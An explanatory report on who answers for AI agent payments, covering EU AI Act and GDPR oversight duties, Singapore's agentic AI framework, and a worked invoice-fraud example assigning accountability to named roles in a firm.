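The EU's AI Act places duties on providers, which develop high-risk AI systems, and on deployers, which use them. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, in logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system. For remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd, the log must identify the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the article doesn't require the log to name the person who approved an action.

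Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As appropriate, a person overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, two qualified people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

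Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a serious risk, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article doesn't mention time for oversight, although "support" could reasonably include it. Mitchell and colleagues criticise governance frameworks more broadly for listing what overseers must be able to do while barely addressing whether they realistically can do it at each decision.

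These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by existing EU safety law. Paying suppliers isn't a listed area, so the invoice firm probably won't have these duties even then.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

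A company can't avoid Article 22 by having someone click a button. European regulators' guidance, which Green quotes, requires oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In April 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam applied a similar test to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software flagged suspected fraud. Uber said employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic.

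The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. A process can therefore fall under Article 22 even when a person makes the final decision.

Article 22 protects people, not companies, so Calder Paper wouldn't have a claim. A self-employed cleaner might have one if the firm's software automatically refused her invoices and she depended on the income.

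### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, has published guidance specifically for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It issued version 1.5 in May and updated it in June. The framework is not law. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the launch announcement from the digital ministry (MDDI), describes the framework's contents as recommendations and emphasises that people remain ultimately accountable.

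The framework first recommends limiting an agent's tools and data before it starts work, and enforcing those limits in software. In one of its case studies, the company Terminal 3 uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a signed credential that sets out which employee records the agent may use and the maximum total it may pay. The hardware blocks anything outside those limits.

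IMDA also recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and for unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database unrelated to its task. Users may add their own checkpoints, and an unanswered request counts as a refusal, as it does at the invoice firm. The framework lists "making payments" among irreversible actions, but elsewhere it describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount, which a firm still has to choose.

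IMDA suggests keeping reviewers effective by measuring how often they reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate is as hard to interpret as the high approval rate among Claude Code users, and Green's evidence suggests that pressure to override more often could make decisions worse. The firm would learn more by planting bad invoices and checking whether reviewers reject them.

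The framework also recommends a central register of agents, each with its own identity tied to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. Tying it to another agent or a department is weak for tracing authority, because an investigator who finds only an agent or "Finance" still has to find out who was in charge. The invoice firm should therefore add a person's name.

The framework divides duties inside the organisation as well. Senior leaders set the permitted uses, product teams build and test the agents, security teams look for weaknesses, and users follow the rules and report problems. The outside parties are model developers, platform and tool providers, and the companies that build the finished system. The deployer should use contracts to settle who is responsible for security, performance and data protection. If a vendor won't explain how its agent works or provide logs, the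 deployer should restrict the agent or replace it.

End users should know what the agent can do, what data it uses and whom to contact when it goes wrong. The framework also suggests telling them their own responsibilities, such as double-checking all the information the agent provides. That could easily leave them taking the blame for failures they had little control over. Mitchell and colleagues say the burden of oversight already falls almost entirely on users, who often lack the means to carry it.

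### Allocating the duties

The invoice firm can combine these ideas by asking whether each person involved could know about a problem and could stop it. It should ask this before anything goes wrong, while it can still change the answers.

1. List the decisions that affect whether a bad payment goes out, including what the approval card shows and how many payments each reviewer receives.
2. Name one person to answer for each decision. For a vendor, name a contact and put the duty in the contract.
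3. Take a bad payment, real or invented, and ask both questions about each person.
4. If either answer is no, provide the missing information, time or power, or give the duty to someone who has them.
5. Repeat the exercise when the rules, the software or the workload changes.

| Role | Duty | What they need in order to know | How they can stop a bad payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy setter (Helen Marsh) | Decides which payments need approval and grants standing permissions | Past losses, sampling results and the worst payment each rule allows | Change or withdraw the rule |
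| Approver (Priya Shah) | Decides on the payments sent to her | An accurate card, the documents and enough time | Refuse, or pass the payment to someone else, without a penalty |
| System owner | Keeps the software, the cards and the logs working as intended | Test results and reports of faults | Pause payments or go back to an earlier release |
| Vendor | Supplies the model or software and discloses its limits | Its own tests and other customers' reports | Warn customers, fix the fault or withdraw the release |
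| Board | Decides whether to use the system and what to spend on oversight | Regular reports on losses and on how many planted errors reviewers catch | Pay for changes or end the system |

"Could have known" has to include what someone would have learned by doing her job. Otherwise Marsh could escape accountability by never opening the sampling report. As with the drunk driver, her accountability depends on whether she was responsible earlier for not knowing later.

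"Could have stopped it" has to be true in practice. Suppose Shah has to do all 260 of the month's single reviews, which need 13 hours, but her manager allows her only four. She then has about 55 seconds for each review. She can still use the refuse button, but her manager should answer for many of the errors she misses.

Several people may pass the test for the same payment. Each answers for their own part and cannot use the others' involvement as an excuse.

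The policy setter has a further duty when no individual approves the payment. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that someone who sets an agent's rules in advance must answer for what it does under them, even if she isn't at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. The paper calls this strict moral answerability. Marsh would have to explain the rule and its result to the people affected, without necessarily being to blame. The supplier then has someone to ask even when nobody fully passes the test.

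### One wrong payment under two systems

A supplier of machine parts invoices the firm twice a year. On 20 October a clerk receives a fake email in this supplier's name with new bank details, and enters them in the register. A genuine invoice for €4,500 arrives on 9 February. It matches the order and the delivery note but doesn't show a bank account, so the software uses the one in the register and the firm pays the fraudster.

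Suppose first that a person has to approve every payment, and Shah approved this one. Her card showed the supplier, the amount, the account number and three matching documents. It didn't show that the firm had never paid this account before. She could have stopped the payment but couldn't reasonably have known that anything was wrong, so she shouldn't take the blame. The system owner meets both parts of the test, because the register keeps earlier account numbers and the card could have compared them with this one. If the card had shown a clear warning and Shah had had her three minutes, she would have to answer for approving the payment.

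Suppose the payment went out under the standing permission, which covers amounts up to €6,000 if the supplier's account hasn't changed for 90 days. No one approved it individually, so the authorisation traces back to Marsh and her rule. The 90 days were supposed to give the firm time to discover a false change of account. But a supplier complains only when an expected payment doesn't arrive, and this supplier wasn't expecting one. Marsh could have foreseen this from a list of suppliers who invoice rarely. She could have prevented the loss by also requiring an earlier payment to the same account that the supplier had confirmed receiving.

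Baum and colleagues distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection, and this distinction can help the firm find the right person to answer for a failure. Marsh's rule was badly specified. If she had required a confirmed earlier payment and a programmer had left that condition out, that would have been a failure of translation, and the system owner would answer for it. If the code had been right but the executor had skipped the check, that would have been a failure of compliance, and the system owner or the vendor would answer for it. If sampling had already found two similar losses and nobody had read the results, that would have been a failure of inspection.

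| Role | If Shah approved the payment | If it went out under the standing permission |
|---|---|---|
| Policy setter | Answers for not requiring a phone call when bank details change | Answers for that, and for relying on 90 days without a payment |
| Approver | Doesn't answer, unless the card warned her and she had time to act | Had no part in it |
| System owner | Answers for the missing comparison on the card | Answers only if the software departed from the rule |
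| Vendor | Answers if it supplied the card and knew of the weakness | Answers if its software misapplied the rule |
| Board | Answers if it knew of similar losses or refused to pay for enough review time | Answers if it knew of similar losses and let the permission continue |

The clerk who changed the register is closest to the mistake and the easiest person to blame. If the firm had trained the clerk to phone suppliers about new bank details and allowed time for it, the clerk should answer for not calling. If nobody had told the clerk to call, then under the test Marsh should answer, because Marsh was responsible for the procedure.

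The fraudster is guilty of the theft in either case, and the firm will normally still owe the real supplier €4,500.
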